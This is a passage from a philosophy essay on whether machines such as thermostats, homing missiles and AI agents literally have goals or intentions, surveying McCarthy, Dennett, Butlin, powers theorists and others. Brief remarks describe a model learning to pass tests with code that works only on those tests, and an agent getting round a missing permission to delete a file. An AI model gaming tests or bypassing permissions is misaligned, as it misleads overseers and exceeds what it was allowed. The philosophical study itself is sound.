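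In a 1953 critique of cybernetics, Hans Jonas had suggested a more specific requirement, that something must have needs to have a purpose of its own. He distinguished serving a purpose from having one. A target-seeking torpedo serves the purpose of the sailors who launch it, as a hammer serves a carpenter's, but it has no purpose of its own. The cyberneticists had described an animal as sense organs and muscles connected by feedback. Jonas thought this left out need, which makes the animal use its senses and muscles. An animal must keep feeding itself to continue existing, while a torpedo can sit unused in a storeroom and still exist.

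Jonas's view explains why it seems wrong to say that a thermostat cares about the temperature, since nothing is at stake for it. But some intentions may not require a need. A woman can intend to finish a crossword although nothing she needs depends on it. Jonas could reply that only a creature with needs can come to care about anything, including crosswords. Caring may have arisen from needs in animals, but it would take a further argument to show that it could not arise without them.

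### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed that ascribing a belief or an intention to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful when it helps us understand the machine, predict its behaviour or repair it.

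McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when a room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* gives it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK). The thermostat has no beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on. It also doesn't understand the concept of being too cold, because the words "the room is too cold" are ours and not the thermostat's.

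McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke people. He gave a more practical example from his own house, where the upstairs rooms were too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve had stuck.

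McCarthy's criteria favour the smallest set of beliefs that accounts for what a system does, so a stone that just lies there has none. Complexity is not enough to give a system a mind either. McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, even though they are more complicated than thermostats. He also rejected Searle's Chinese room argument. He argued that the man in the room and the program he is carrying out could be like Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, who share a body, so one might understand what the other does not.

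McCarthy's account of intention uses a counterfactual. A machine's output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To decide what would have happened, we use a simplified theory of the machine, change one component and leave the others alone. In his abstract illustration, a quantity u depends on three others:

u = f(x, y, z), where f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5.

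Suppose x, y and z are all 1. It is then true within the theory that u would have been 5 if x had been 2. Changing x in the real world might also change y, but the theory doesn't account for this.

We can apply the idea to a thermostat by treating its "belief" about the room's temperature and its "intended" temperature as separate components. Suppose the room is at 18°C, the dial is at 20°C and the heater is on. If the intended temperature had been 15°C and the registered room temperature the same, the heater would have been off. Turning on the heater therefore counts as a deliberate action.

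Most people will find this hard to accept, and McCarthy's own standard helps explain why. If we learn that a man intends to warm his room, we can expect him to light a fire if the radiator breaks, or perhaps to change his mind when he sees the price of gas. We can expect neither from a thermostat, so "it intends to warm the room" expresses much less information about the thermostat than about the man. McCarthy could reply that he deliberately ascribes mental qualities one at a time, and that a machine can have one without the others. But it is doubtful that a state with no connections to beliefs, plans and desires would still be an intention.

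McCarthy also says that his reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines all concern the limits of our knowledge. For example, we often can't observe a program's exact state, and simulating it might take a billion times too long. These are good reasons to talk about a machine's beliefs, but they don't show that it has any. In the same way, navigators find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere around the Earth, even though no such sphere exists.

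### A coin tester goes to Panama

Daniel Dennett denies that there is a deep difference between a useful description of this sort and the truth about a mind. We take what he calls the "intentional stance" when we predict what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them rationally. In his view, people have beliefs and desires because this strategy predicts their behavior so well, and no further inner fact is required.

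In a 1987 book, Dennett supported this view with a device from an American soft-drink machine that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. He called it a "two-bitser", after the slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the device enters a physical state, Q, which we might take to mean "a US quarter is here now". The device sometimes also enters Q when someone inserts a slug, a worthless disc much like a quarter, and it sometimes rejects a genuine quarter. We call these mistakes. But whether the device is a quarter detector or a quarter-or-slug detector depends on what its designers, owners and users intend, not on its physical make-up.

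Suppose someone ships the device to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints made quarter-balboas for Panama from the same metal stock as US quarters. The two coins have different designs, but standard vending machines cannot tell them apart. Nothing inside the device has changed, and a quarter-balboa puts it into the same physical state as before. But in Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct, and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

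According to Dennett, what the device's state means when it accepts its first quarter-balboa in Panama depends on why the device is there. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it detects one correctly the first time, even if its counter still includes the quarters from its ten years in the United States. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, although someone may soon notice how useful it is.

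Searle, Fodor and Dretske could agree with all of this, since they thought such devices get any meaning they have from people, but they disagreed with Dennett about people themselves. Suppose a man called Jones unknowingly travels to a planet whose animals look just like horses but belong to another species, and he sees one. Dennett's opponents thought there must be a fact, however hard to discover, about whether Jones believes he is seeing a horse or one of these other animals. Dennett thought there was no deeper fact about Jones than there is about the coin tester.

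Dennett asks the reader to imagine wanting to see the twenty-fifth century. You will have to hibernate until 2401, so you build a robot to carry your capsule, find energy and avoid danger. You can't steer it while you are asleep, so it has to make its own plans, learn from its errors and negotiate with other robots. If an artefact can have only derived intentionality, the robot doesn't really plan anything. But Dennett argues that natural selection produced people in a similar way, as machines for preserving genes. If the robot's intentionality is derived because it exists to serve you, then ours is also derived, from the process that made us.

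Dennett himself sees a difficulty with this comparison. The robot's designer had intentions, but genes have none and natural selection doesn't represent anything, so there was no earlier intentionality from which ours could be derived. Searle can accept that our intentionality evolved and still deny that it is derived.

The robot is a harder case for the view that a machine's intentions really belong to its makers. Dennett points out that another robot might persuade yours to give up its mission and join a different project. Since you intended the opposite, "The robot intends to abandon the capsule" could not then be an indirect remark about your intentions, so it would have to be either false or true of the robot itself.

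On Dennett's view, machines can more easily have literal intentions, but those intentions might be less useful for explaining their goals. He holds that when two interpretations are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is correct. "It intends to hit the aircraft" and "it intends to reach the heat" both predict a Sidewinder missile's flight fairly well. If neither interpretation is better, the missile's intention doesn't settle whether it failed when it followed a flare, which is the question the intention was introduced to settle.

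### When a mechanical explanation is enough

Bennett objects to attributing a goal to a thermostat because a single mechanism already explains everything it does. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he concludes that it is therefore false, not just unnecessary, to say that the thermostat has a goal.

McCarthy had partly anticipated this. He pointed out that different thermostats measure and represent temperature in different ways, so we can ascribe the same beliefs to many devices with different mechanisms. But Bennett's condition concerns the behaviour of one system, so a thermostat with a metal strip does not meet it just because another thermostat uses an electronic sensor.

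Bennett argues that a cat's beliefs and desires add something to the explanation of its behavior, even if chemistry could explain its every movement too. He accepts that a chemical explanation of any single movement would go deeper, but says it would not show what the cat's different ways of hunting have in common. In each of them, the cat has evidence that something it can do will get it food, and does it. This pattern also lets us predict that the cat will go after a rabbit somehow, even if we can't predict which muscles it will use.

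Bennett distinguishes sensory kinds from evidential kinds. "Strips bent by a certain amount" is a sensory kind, because we can describe its members without saying what they are evidence of. "Signs that food is near" is an evidential kind, and its members may have nothing else in common. He thinks we are entitled to attribute beliefs and desires when an animal's inputs belong together only as evidence. This is a matter of degree. The attribution is fully legitimate if thousands of mechanisms are involved, and "permissible but not very good" in intermediate cases.

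Dennett's coin tester does badly by this standard because it responds to only one narrow range of physical properties. But a machine made of metal or silicon could meet the standard if it recognised the same situation from very different evidence and dealt with it in very different ways.

### Do neurons literally prefer things?

The philosopher Carrie Figdor reached a more liberal conclusion by looking at how biologists write. They report that neurons prefer certain stimuli, that plants and fruit flies decide, and that bacteria communicate. In *On the Proper Domain of Psychological Predicates* (2017), Figdor argued that we should take such reports literally by default. She developed this view, which she calls Literalism, in her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*. On this view, "decide" refers to the same capacity whether scientists apply it to a fruit fly or a person.

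A review of *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Figdor's main argument as one of elimination. When scientists apply psychological words to neurons and bacteria, the words might be nonsense, metaphorical, technical terms with a new meaning, or literal. Figdor rejects the first three options. She thinks the metaphor view begs the question by assuming that the words properly apply only to people.

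Figdor regards the technical view as her strongest rival. In the blog post *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she discusses fruit flies whose choices fit the drift-diffusion model, a mathematical model that psychologists also use for human decisions. In this model, noisy evidence for the options builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the animal then chooses. Someone who holds the technical view can say that "decision" refers only to a pattern of behaviour in the fly but to something richer in a person. Figdor asks for a reason for this distinction that doesn't assume human decisions are the standard. A difference from humans isn't enough, since we accept that mantis shrimp see even though their eyes are unlike ours.

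The reviewer suggests that a word might instead refer to a capacity in another species that is similar to the human one, but neither the same nor a lesser version of it. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), a commentary on the book, argues that most of these uses only extend the words' existing senses, which may concern behaviour alone. If so, a biologist can truthfully say that a plant "wants" water without claiming that it has the kind of desire a thirsty person has.

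Even if Figdor is right about biology, it does not follow that missiles intend anything. She explains in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that Literalism is a claim about what the statements mean, and all of them might be false. "The missile intends to hit the aircraft" could therefore be literal and false. Her argument also depends on successful scientific models that apply to both people and other organisms, but control engineers can model a missile fully with terms such as "error signal". However, Figdor says that the restriction to living things is empirical and may be temporary if artificial intelligence advances far enough.

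### What learning adds

The robot Dennett imagined no longer seems so remote. By 2026, companies were running language models as agents that could work for hours on a programming task, writing code, reading error messages, and changing their approach. These systems were not built to give a single fixed response. They also learn, and some philosophers think learning can give a machine goals of its own.

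Dretske thought an engineer could build something that later acquired original intentionality, but not something that had it from the start. On his theory, an output is an action if the system has learned to produce it in response to an inner state, partly because that state correlates with some feature of the environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that AlexNet, a program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets it too. Through training, AlexNet develops inner patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas and cause it to answer "panda". It has the function of classifying images, but it does not seem to be pursuing anything.

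AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the program receives the correct answer after each attempt and adjusts itself to come closer next time. AlexNet's answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, a program receives only a numerical reward, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score.

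DQN estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking each action a in each situation s. After an action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and the program corrects half of each error. Opening a chest earns 10 points, so the error is 10 and the estimated value of opening the chest rises to 5. Walking to the chest earns nothing, but the next time the program walks there, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimated value of walking to the chest rises to 2.25. The program will now choose walking to the chest over picking up a coin worth 1 point that leads to nothing else.

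The program has come to walk to the chest because of what walking there makes possible. Butlin thinks this distinguishes agents. An agent's outputs must result from learning that is sensitive to how they affect later inputs and contribute to reward over a whole episode. By this standard DQN as a whole has a goal, whereas features of AlexNet have only functions. Butlin says a program that learned to copy DQN's moves by supervised learning might play exactly as DQN does but would have no goal, because its learning was not sensitive to the consequences of its moves. As with theories on which functions depend on history, two systems can behave the same way now and still differ in whether they have goals.

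In 2022, Butlin denied that language models such as GPT-3 were agents. Their basic training consists of predicting the next word of existing texts, and a prediction does not change which word comes next. Developers have since trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. A model runs a command, reads the result, tries something else and receives a reward if, say, the finished program passes its tests. Its outputs change its later inputs, and the training reinforces whole sequences that succeed. The reward may come only at the end, but Butlin had already accepted that learning from the total reward that follows each action is sufficient for agency. By his standard, these models seem to have goals.

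A model's goals may not be the ones its developers had in mind. If a model learns to pass tests by writing code that works only on those tests, its training history fits the goal "pass the tests" better than the goal "write a good program". Anyone who says the model failed to reach its goal must be relying on what the developers wanted.

Butlin also says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind when she acts. His account could show that a machine literally has a goal without showing that it intends anything. It explains the goal by a history of learning and reward, so no intention is needed to explain it.

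### Do language models mean what they plan?

A language-model agent often writes down what it is going to do. It may write that it will reproduce a bug, find its cause and repair it, and then do so. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that such systems literally have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and defend these as literal descriptions rather than metaphor or pretence. They then argue that answering a question implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention.

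The inference depends on its first step, that the machine answers questions. A pocket calculator also gives answers, but few people would infer that it knows arithmetic. So either "answer" has a weaker sense that does not imply knowledge, or we need to know more before we say that a machine answers in the stronger sense. Cappelen and Dever can point out that ChatGPT does far more than a calculator, such as explaining and correcting its answers. This is a good reply, but it relies, as Bennett would, on the variety of what the system does rather than on the word "answer".

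*Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, describes a chatbot as playing a character, which lets us use words such as "wants" without attributing human mental states to the program. "It intends to apologise" might then be true in the way that "Hamlet intends to avenge his father" is true. But the actor who plays Hamlet doesn't kill anyone, whereas an agent that plays a character who intends to delete a file may delete a real file. If it also looks for the file in several places and finds a way round a missing permission, we need to explain the agent's behaviour as well as the character's.

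As a compromise, David Chalmers proposed in 2025 that we speak of a language model's "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A model has these if we can interpret its behaviour as expressing beliefs and desires. We can then describe the model accurately while leaving open whether it has real beliefs and desires. The pilot's remark about the missile might be true in a similar extended sense, but Chalmers's prefix makes the extension explicit.

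Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention settles what a person will do, so that she does not keep reconsidering it. It also leads her to look for ways to do it and rules out conflicting plans. A woman who intends to fly to Rome on Friday will look for a ticket and turn down a lunch in London that day. A Sidewinder missile does none of this. A programming agent that has decided to keep an old file format may work out how to do so, and reject a quicker solution because it would break the format.

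If having an intention just means having a state that plays this role, some of these agents plausibly do literally have intentions, although less stable ones than most people's. They also meet Bennett's condition better than a thermostat does, because an error message, a user's complaint and a slow response can all lead an agent to find the same fault, despite having little in common except what they are evidence of. Searle would reply that the agent is only running a program, and Jonas that it has no needs. These replies would show that the agent's intentions are merely as-if only if having an intention requires more than a state that plays the right role, which is the point at issue.

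### Measuring intention

Some computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test for it. *The Reasons That Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition on an agent's reasons. Roughly, an agent intends to bring about an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. The paper applies this definition to reinforcement learners and language models by studying how these systems behave.

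In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, which turns on a light and, without his knowing, alerts a prowler. If the light were certain to come on anyway, he would be just as happy to leave the switch alone, so under this definition he intends to turn on the light. If something else were certain to alert the prowler, he would still flip the switch because he would still want the light, so he does not intend to alert the prowler. The definition therefore separates an intended effect from a side effect of the same movement.

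But a thermostat can pass a behavioural version of this test, since the heater would stay off if the sun were certain to warm the room. The definition also refers to what would be "just as good" for the agent, which presupposes that the agent has preferences. We can use it to identify which effects a system aims at once we treat the system as having preferences, but not to determine whether it literally has them.

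*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, builds on Dennett's idea. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it is pursuing a certain goal than if we assume that it chooses at random. Suppose a mouse repeatedly chooses between two doors, one with cheese behind it. A random guess gives each door a probability of ½. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, assuming that it wants cheese lets us predict every choice with certainty, and the score is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit per choice. If it goes to the cheese nine times out of ten, the best prediction based on that goal scores about 0.53 bits. If it goes there only half the time, the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues also tested programs that moved around a grid, and found that the score fell as they made more of the moves random.

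A thermostat that always chooses correctly between "on" and "off" would score 1 bit per choice, the same as the perfect mouse. The score is meant to measure how useful it is to treat a system as pursuing a goal, so it cannot show that the mouse has an intention and the thermostat does not.

To test whether a machine literally intends something, an experimenter would have to look for a state that does what an intention does. With a programming agent, the experimenter could change one line of its stored plan halfway through a task. If the agent then looked for ways to carry out the changed plan and dropped the steps that no longer fitted, the plan would be controlling its behaviour much as an intention controls a person's. If the agent carried on as before, the plan would have been only a description, and any intention would have to be in some other state.

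## Could physical things have intentionality without minds?

To show that a machine literally intends something, one must find a state in it that resembles a person's intention, and a homing missile seems to have no such state. But Tugby worded his objection about metaphor in terms of intentionality, the property of being about or directed at something. Some philosophers think that things without minds can have this property too. If they are right, a missile or even a lump of salt can literally have intentionality without thinking or wanting anything.

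### Salt that never gets wet

Salt is soluble in water, but a particular lump may never dissolve. In an example from *Teleological Dispositions* (2017), by Nick Kroll, someone uses up the lump to make hydrochloric acid. The lump was still soluble, and its solubility was directed at dissolving rather than at another outcome, such as shattering.

Philosophers who regard dispositions like solubility as real and irreducible features of things usually call them powers. On their view, a power is directed at an outcome, which they call its manifestation. Shape seems different, since a triangular tile is not directed at any event just by being triangular. Categoricalists, who reject powers, think that no property is directed at anything by its own nature and that the laws of nature determine what things do. Tugby and other powers theorists think that things behave as they do because of their own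 properties.

A child can think about a unicorn although unicorns don't exist, and salt can be directed at dissolving even if it never dissolves. C. B. Martin and Karl Pfeifer drew this parallel in 1986, U. T. Place took it up in 1996, and George Molnar made it central to a 2003 book on powers. As Oderberg explains in *Finality revived* (2017), they drew different conclusions from it. Martin and Pfeifer concluded that the usual marks of intentionality do not distinguish minds from everything else, and suggested looking for the source of intentionality in perceptual experience. Place called intentionality the mark of dispositions, though he thought that one of its usual features did not apply to them. Molnar held that powers literally have intentionality, but that this "physical intentionality" differs from the mental kind because it involves neither consciousness nor representation.

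Electrons have powers such as charge and spin, so on Molnar's view they have intentionality, and Brentano was wrong to say that only mental phenomena have it. Molnar did not want to save Brentano's claim by saying that electrons have minds. He pointed out that physical intentionality implies that matter has minds only if Brentano was right, which is the point in dispute. William Bauer (not the Bauer who asked whether natural selection sets real standards) also defended physical intentionality in *Causal Powers and the Intentionality Continuum* (2022). If intentionality forms a continuum, as the title suggests, then people have a more developed form of something electrons have, and machines would not have to acquire it from nothing.

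This view would answer one version of the metaphor objection, because a missile has powers and would therefore literally have intentionality. But it would not follow that the missile intends anything, any more than an electron intends to repel another electron. A Sidewinder missile also has powers to rust and to melt, and these would have intentionality just as its power to reach an aircraft would. We would still need to know which power gives the missile its goal.

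### Do powers have the marks of intentionality?

Most powers theorists agree that powers are in some sense directed at their manifestations, but disagree about whether thoughts are directed in the same sense. Stephen Mumford objected in 1999 that an arrow can be directed at a target without being about it. He also asked whether a soluble substance "strives" to dissolve, and thought that saying so came close to animism. Alexander Bird, who compared the two thermostats, added in 2007 that striving requires a concept of what one is striving for, and that salt has no such concept.

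Anna Marmodoro reached the same conclusion in 2022 by nearly the opposite argument. According to Tugby, she thinks that powers do strive, in that they causally work to bring about their manifestations once activated, whereas a thought can be about something without doing anything to bring it about. Her contrast works well for beliefs but less well for intentions, since a person who intends to open a window usually goes on to open it. In this respect, powers resemble intentions more than beliefs do. But a power still lacks a thought of the outcome, which is what made intention useful for explaining failed goals.

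Bird accepts that a power, like a thought, can be directed at something that does not exist. Oderberg argues that this is a poor reason for putting powers and thoughts in the same class, because mere possibilities share this feature and some thoughts and powers lack it. "There could be a golden mountain" can be true even though no golden mountain exists, but a possibility is nothing like a thought. Some states of mind guarantee their objects. If a woman sees a fox, there is a fox, and if she knows that it is raining, it is raining. Some powers are also bound to manifest. People are mortal, so they will die. Uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, so on average half of any sample that lasts that long will have decayed.

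Another mark of intentionality is that replacing one name for something with another can make a true statement false. In Tugby's example, Sapna believes that George Orwell wrote *1984* but does not believe that Eric Blair did, presumably because she doesn't know that Eric Blair was Orwell's real name. Molnar thought that the same could happen with statements about powers. Acid can turn litmus paper red, and red is the colour of post boxes, but it sounds wrong to say that acid can turn litmus paper the colour of post boxes.

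Bird replied that the substitution sounds wrong only if "the colour of post boxes" means whatever colour they happen to be. If somebody painted them all green, acid would still turn litmus paper red, because it has no power to match the paper to post boxes. If the phrase means the colour post boxes actually are, the substitution works, because acid can turn the paper that colour. No such clarification helps with Sapna, because both names already refer to the same man.

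Martin and Pfeifer had a harder example. Suppose an acid can turn a strip of paper into the only pink thing in a room, and the only pink thing in the room is also the only thing there that weighs two grams. It does not follow that the acid can turn the strip into the only thing that weighs two grams. Oderberg compares this to a puzzle by the medieval logician John Buridan. You bought raw meat yesterday and ate what you bought, but it does not follow that you ate raw meat, because you cooked it first. Nobody would conclude from this that eating resembles thinking. Both inferences fail because they ignore whether something changed. Cooking changed the meat, but the strip already weighed two grams before the acid touched it. If Oderberg is right, powers do not have this mark of intentionality at all.

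Thoughts can also be indeterminate. Someone can think of a pint pot as being somewhere on the bar without thinking of it as in any particular place, although a real pot has to be in one. Molnar looked for similar indeterminacy in powers that work by chance. In the double-slit experiment, physicists send electrons through a barrier with two slits and record where they hit a screen. Nobody can predict exactly where a given electron will land, so its power of motion seems indeterminate too.

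Bird thinks that this confuses indeterminacy with indeterminism. Tugby explains that the two have different sources. The person thinking of the pot has ignored details that she could in principle fill in, and she is not unsure which place she is thinking of. In the electron's case there are no ignored details, and the electron will land in one definite place that its present state does not determine.

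Oderberg finds a better parallel in ordinary powers that involve no chance. Salt's solubility is a power to dissolve in water, not in a particular glass at a particular time. A power limits its bearer to a certain kind of outcome but leaves open when and where that outcome occurs. Oderberg calls this "specific indifference". Thoughts have it too, but with more freedom. Fred can think of birds as animals that fly and later as animals that reproduce, and he is thinking about birds both times. Salt always dissolves in water the same way, with water molecules breaking the ionic bonds in its crystals, and it cannot dissolve the way sugar does. Oderberg concludes that thinking involves abstraction, which has no counterpart in physical powers.

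A defender of physical intentionality can reply that the parallel need not be perfect, because intentionality might be a broad kind with mental and physical varieties. The dispute is partly about a word. Kroll says he would join the other side if someone showed that his notion of directedness falls under a general notion of intentionality. But the failure of substitution matters for goals, because it shows that a state of mind picks out its object in a particular way. Tremel intended to hit an aircraft, but he need not have intended to hit the hottest thing in the sky, even if the aircraft was that thing.

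### Ends without aboutness

Kroll accepts that powers are directed but denies that they are intentional. He compares Steve's drive to Boston, a vase's fragility, and a boy's belief that Santa has red cheeks. The drive is directed at getting to Boston in what seems to be much the same way as the fragility is directed at breaking. The belief is directed at Santa only in the sense that it is about him. Kroll concludes that a disposition is directed at its manifestation as an end, without being about it or representing it.

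He then identifies having a disposition with being in a state of this kind. If M is a type of event and C is a condition, then being disposed to M when C is being in a state directed at the end that one Ms when C. For salt, M is dissolving and C is being in water. Kroll does not define "directed at an end" in other terms, but he says what follows from it:

- If something activates the disposition, either the thing Ms immediately or a process begins that is directed at the end that it Ms.
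- If a process is directed at an end E, then, because it is so directed, E would come about if the process continued without interruption.

Salt in a jar is disposed to dissolve, but no process is under way. When a cook drops it into water, it starts to dissolve. If she takes it out half-dissolved, the process doesn't reach its end, but it would have if she had left the salt in the water. But Kroll thinks that when someone drops a vase in bubble wrap, the wrap stops the vase's disposition to break from being active at all, so no process of breaking begins.

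The counterfactual accounts of goals failed partly because nobody could say what an obstacle was without mentioning the goal or saying something trivial. Kroll instead starts from the claim that a process has an end, and explains an interruption as something that stops the process from reaching it. This would be circular as a definition of ends, but Kroll is not trying to define them.

Kroll expects some readers to respond, "You can't be serious." He answers that there is a general notion of an end that does not require a goal, purpose, design or function. He supports this with sentences such as "the salt is dissolving" and "the universe is expanding", which describe events in progress. Such an event may stop early, and he argues that we can best understand it as directed at a later state. This will not convince philosophers who reject his account of these sentences. Even if he is right,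 an end in his sense is much less than a goal, since he agrees that the universe does not have the goal of expanding.

Kroll gives the example of a computer processor, which is disposed to overheat when it runs many demanding processes, so engineers fit it with a fan. On his account, the processor is in a state directed at overheating, but nobody would say that overheating is its goal.

### Which ends are goals?

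Tugby proposes that a goal is the end that a complex system's power is directed at, if that power is plastic and persistent. A marble's roundness is directed at rolling, but if someone pushes a rolling marble off course, it does not steer back, whereas a homing missile does. Both have powers directed at ends, but on this view only the missile has a goal.

Nagel used plasticity and persistence to explain what makes a system directed at anything. Tugby thinks every power is already directed at an end, and uses the same two notions to pick out the powers whose ends are goals. He leans towards requiring only a little of each, and suggests the water cycle may well be goal-directed.

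The theory distinguishes having a power from exercising it. A missile in its holding bay has the power to seek a target, but it doesn't exercise that power until it is launched. The distinction might also help with the cat at the mousehole, which has both the power to catch mice and the power to get cream. A powers theorist can say that the cat's crouching is part of a process directed at a mouse. But she has to treat this as a basic fact, since the crouching would look the same if it were directed at cream.

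It may still seem mysterious that a power can be directed at something that never happens, since, as David Armstrong complained, the power would have to point to a thing that does not exist. Tugby answers that solubility is directed at dissolving as a type, not at any particular case of it. As a Platonist, he thinks this type exists as an abstract entity even if nothing ever dissolves. Oderberg replies that this adds a second mystery without removing the first. A person needs sounds to hear, but she could have the power of hearing in a silent world, and Oderberg thinks her power would be a fact about her, not a relation to something abstract.

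### A missile that misses

On Tugby's theory, launching the Sidewinder activated its power to hit an aircraft and so began a process directed at that end. Something, perhaps a flare, interrupted the process. The missile therefore had the goal of hitting an aircraft, although it never hit one, regardless of what anyone had in mind. The same would be true of a missile assembled by a storm. The theory can also allow for a system that always fails. Tugby says that Ehring's bird, which usually only wounds its prey, can have the power to kill if it has the right anatomical and psychological features, even if the interference comes from inside the bird.

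But this description assumes that the missile's power is a power to hit aircraft. If it is instead a power to reach sources of heat, then the flare interrupted nothing, and a missile that reached the flare would have achieved its goal. The missile's flight is plastic and persistent with respect to both outcomes. Bird's point about acid seems to favour heat as the goal, because a simple heat-seeking missile doesn't track aircraft as such, just as acid doesn't track the colour of post boxes.

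Tugby says that a system's goal is whatever its characteristic powers are directed towards, so he needs to explain why hitting aircraft is characteristic of a Sidewinder missile and reaching heat is not. The easiest answer is that people build Sidewinders to hit aircraft, but that relies on the intentions his theory was meant to do without. The missile that always passes ten metres to the left of its target raises the same difficulty. It may have a power to hit aircraft that an internal fault masks, or a power to miss them by ten metres that is working properly.

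Tremel intended to bring down that particular Su-22. If powers are directed at types of outcome, the Sidewinder's power is directed at hitting an aircraft, but not at hitting any particular one. Perhaps the process that begins at launch has a particular target because the seeker follows the heat of a particular engine. But by that reasoning, the flare becomes the target as soon as the seeker starts to follow it.

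A powers theorist can insist that there is a fact about the missile's end even if no test could reveal it. But if the power is intrinsic to the missile, two physically identical missiles must have the same end, whatever their makers wanted. Bird's two thermostats are a counterexample if he is right that only one is achieving its goal. Tugby could reasonably reply that only the other thermostat's user has failed, not the thermostat itself. But someone could equally say that a missile that reaches a flare has achieved its goal and only the pilot has failed.

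### Goals beyond anything's power

Tugby accepts that his theory may not cover every goal. Ehring described a man, Smith, whose goal is to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light, and it is hard to believe that anything has the power to do that. Tugby thinks Platonism may help here too. Scientists reason about frictionless planes, which the laws of nature rule out, so perhaps there are types of outcome that could never occur in our world, and powers directed at them.

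He doubts that there are types for logical impossibilities, so a mathematician who tries to prove a false conjecture remains a problem for the theory. One option he considers is that intentional action involves a separate form of goal-directedness that needs no corresponding power, though he says this would make the theory less unified.

Some goals raise a similar problem although they are not strictly impossible. Kroll adapts a story about Mary, a very bad swimmer who believes she must swim the Atlantic to save her soul. She sets out from near Boston and drowns after an hour. Kroll says that she was trying to swim to the other side but was not swimming there. So crossing the Atlantic was Mary's goal, but her swim was not directed at that end in the way dissolving salt is directed at having dissolved. Her intention explains her goal better than any power she had to cross an ocean.

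A machine could be in a similar position to the mathematician. Imagine that a programmer who knows little arithmetic sets a computer to search for an even prime number greater than two. No such number exists, so the computer has no power to find one. If finding one is still its goal, the obvious explanation is that the programmer intended it to find one. A powers theorist could reply that the computer's only goal is to test one number after another, and that it succeeds at this.

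### What giving up reduction does to the circularity objection

The circularity objection was aimed at reductionists. Tugby makes a similar point about designers in his paper on goals and dispositions, writing that if we had to ground a machine's goal in its designer's intentions, we would be "merely explaining one teleological notion in terms of another". This is a fair point against Nagel. But Tugby's own theory explains goals by powers directed at ends, and "end" is a teleological notion too. Since he accepts that notion without reducing it, he cannot reject intention just because it is teleological.

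Tugby treats the directedness of powers as basic and uses it to explain the goals of missiles. A philosopher who prefers intention can do the same with people's intentions. The two theories would then have the same structure, so circularity would be no reason to prefer Tugby's.

The objection about scope remains, because powers exist everywhere but intentions exist only where there are minds. If a tree's roots and an accidental thermostat literally have goals, neither their own intentions nor a human maker's can explain those goals, but Tugby's theory might. This advantage is smaller for manufactured machines, because they all have makers.

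### Does primitive directedness explain more than intention did?

A theory can apply to more things without explaining them better. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman complained that Kroll's directedness is no better understood than the dispositions it is supposed to explain. In *Indirect Directness*, McKitrick also doubts that it explains how dispositions are directed at outcomes that may never happen, at least until Kroll clarifies several points. Intention may be hard to define too, but people are at least familiar with it from their own lives.

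Kroll's best argument concerns fundamental properties. If an electron's charge is fundamental, there may be no deeper property to explain why the electron would repel another one that came near it. We could accept as a brute fact that it would. Kroll prefers to say that what a thing would do depends on how it is, and that the electron would repel its neighbour because its charge is a state directed at that end.

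This gives us some reason to accept primitive directedness in fundamental physics, but a missile is not fundamental. Tugby argues that the powers of whole systems still help explain what happens, even if lower-level powers ground them. For example, we would not learn much about the function of the thymus, an organ of the immune system, from a description of electrons and protons. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only physics explains anything. But an engineer's description of the missile's guidance system doesn't mention electrons and protons either, and it explains the flight without specifying whether the goal was an aircraft or a source of heat.

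Tremel intended to bring down an aircraft, so hitting a flare would not have fulfilled that intention, whereas the missile's power distinguishes between aircraft and flares only if we have already described it as a power to hit aircraft.

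## Can non-living goals be explained without intention or primitive purpose?

Tugby locates a missile's goal in its own powers, and he does not try to explain why those powers have ends. In 2012 the biologist Daniel McShea suggested looking outside the missile. On his view, which he has since developed with Gunnar Babcock, a larger physical structure, which he calls a field, surrounds a goal-directed system and steers it. His theory explains the goals of missiles and bacteria without mentioning intentions or treating any purpose as basic.

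### A bacterium in a gradient

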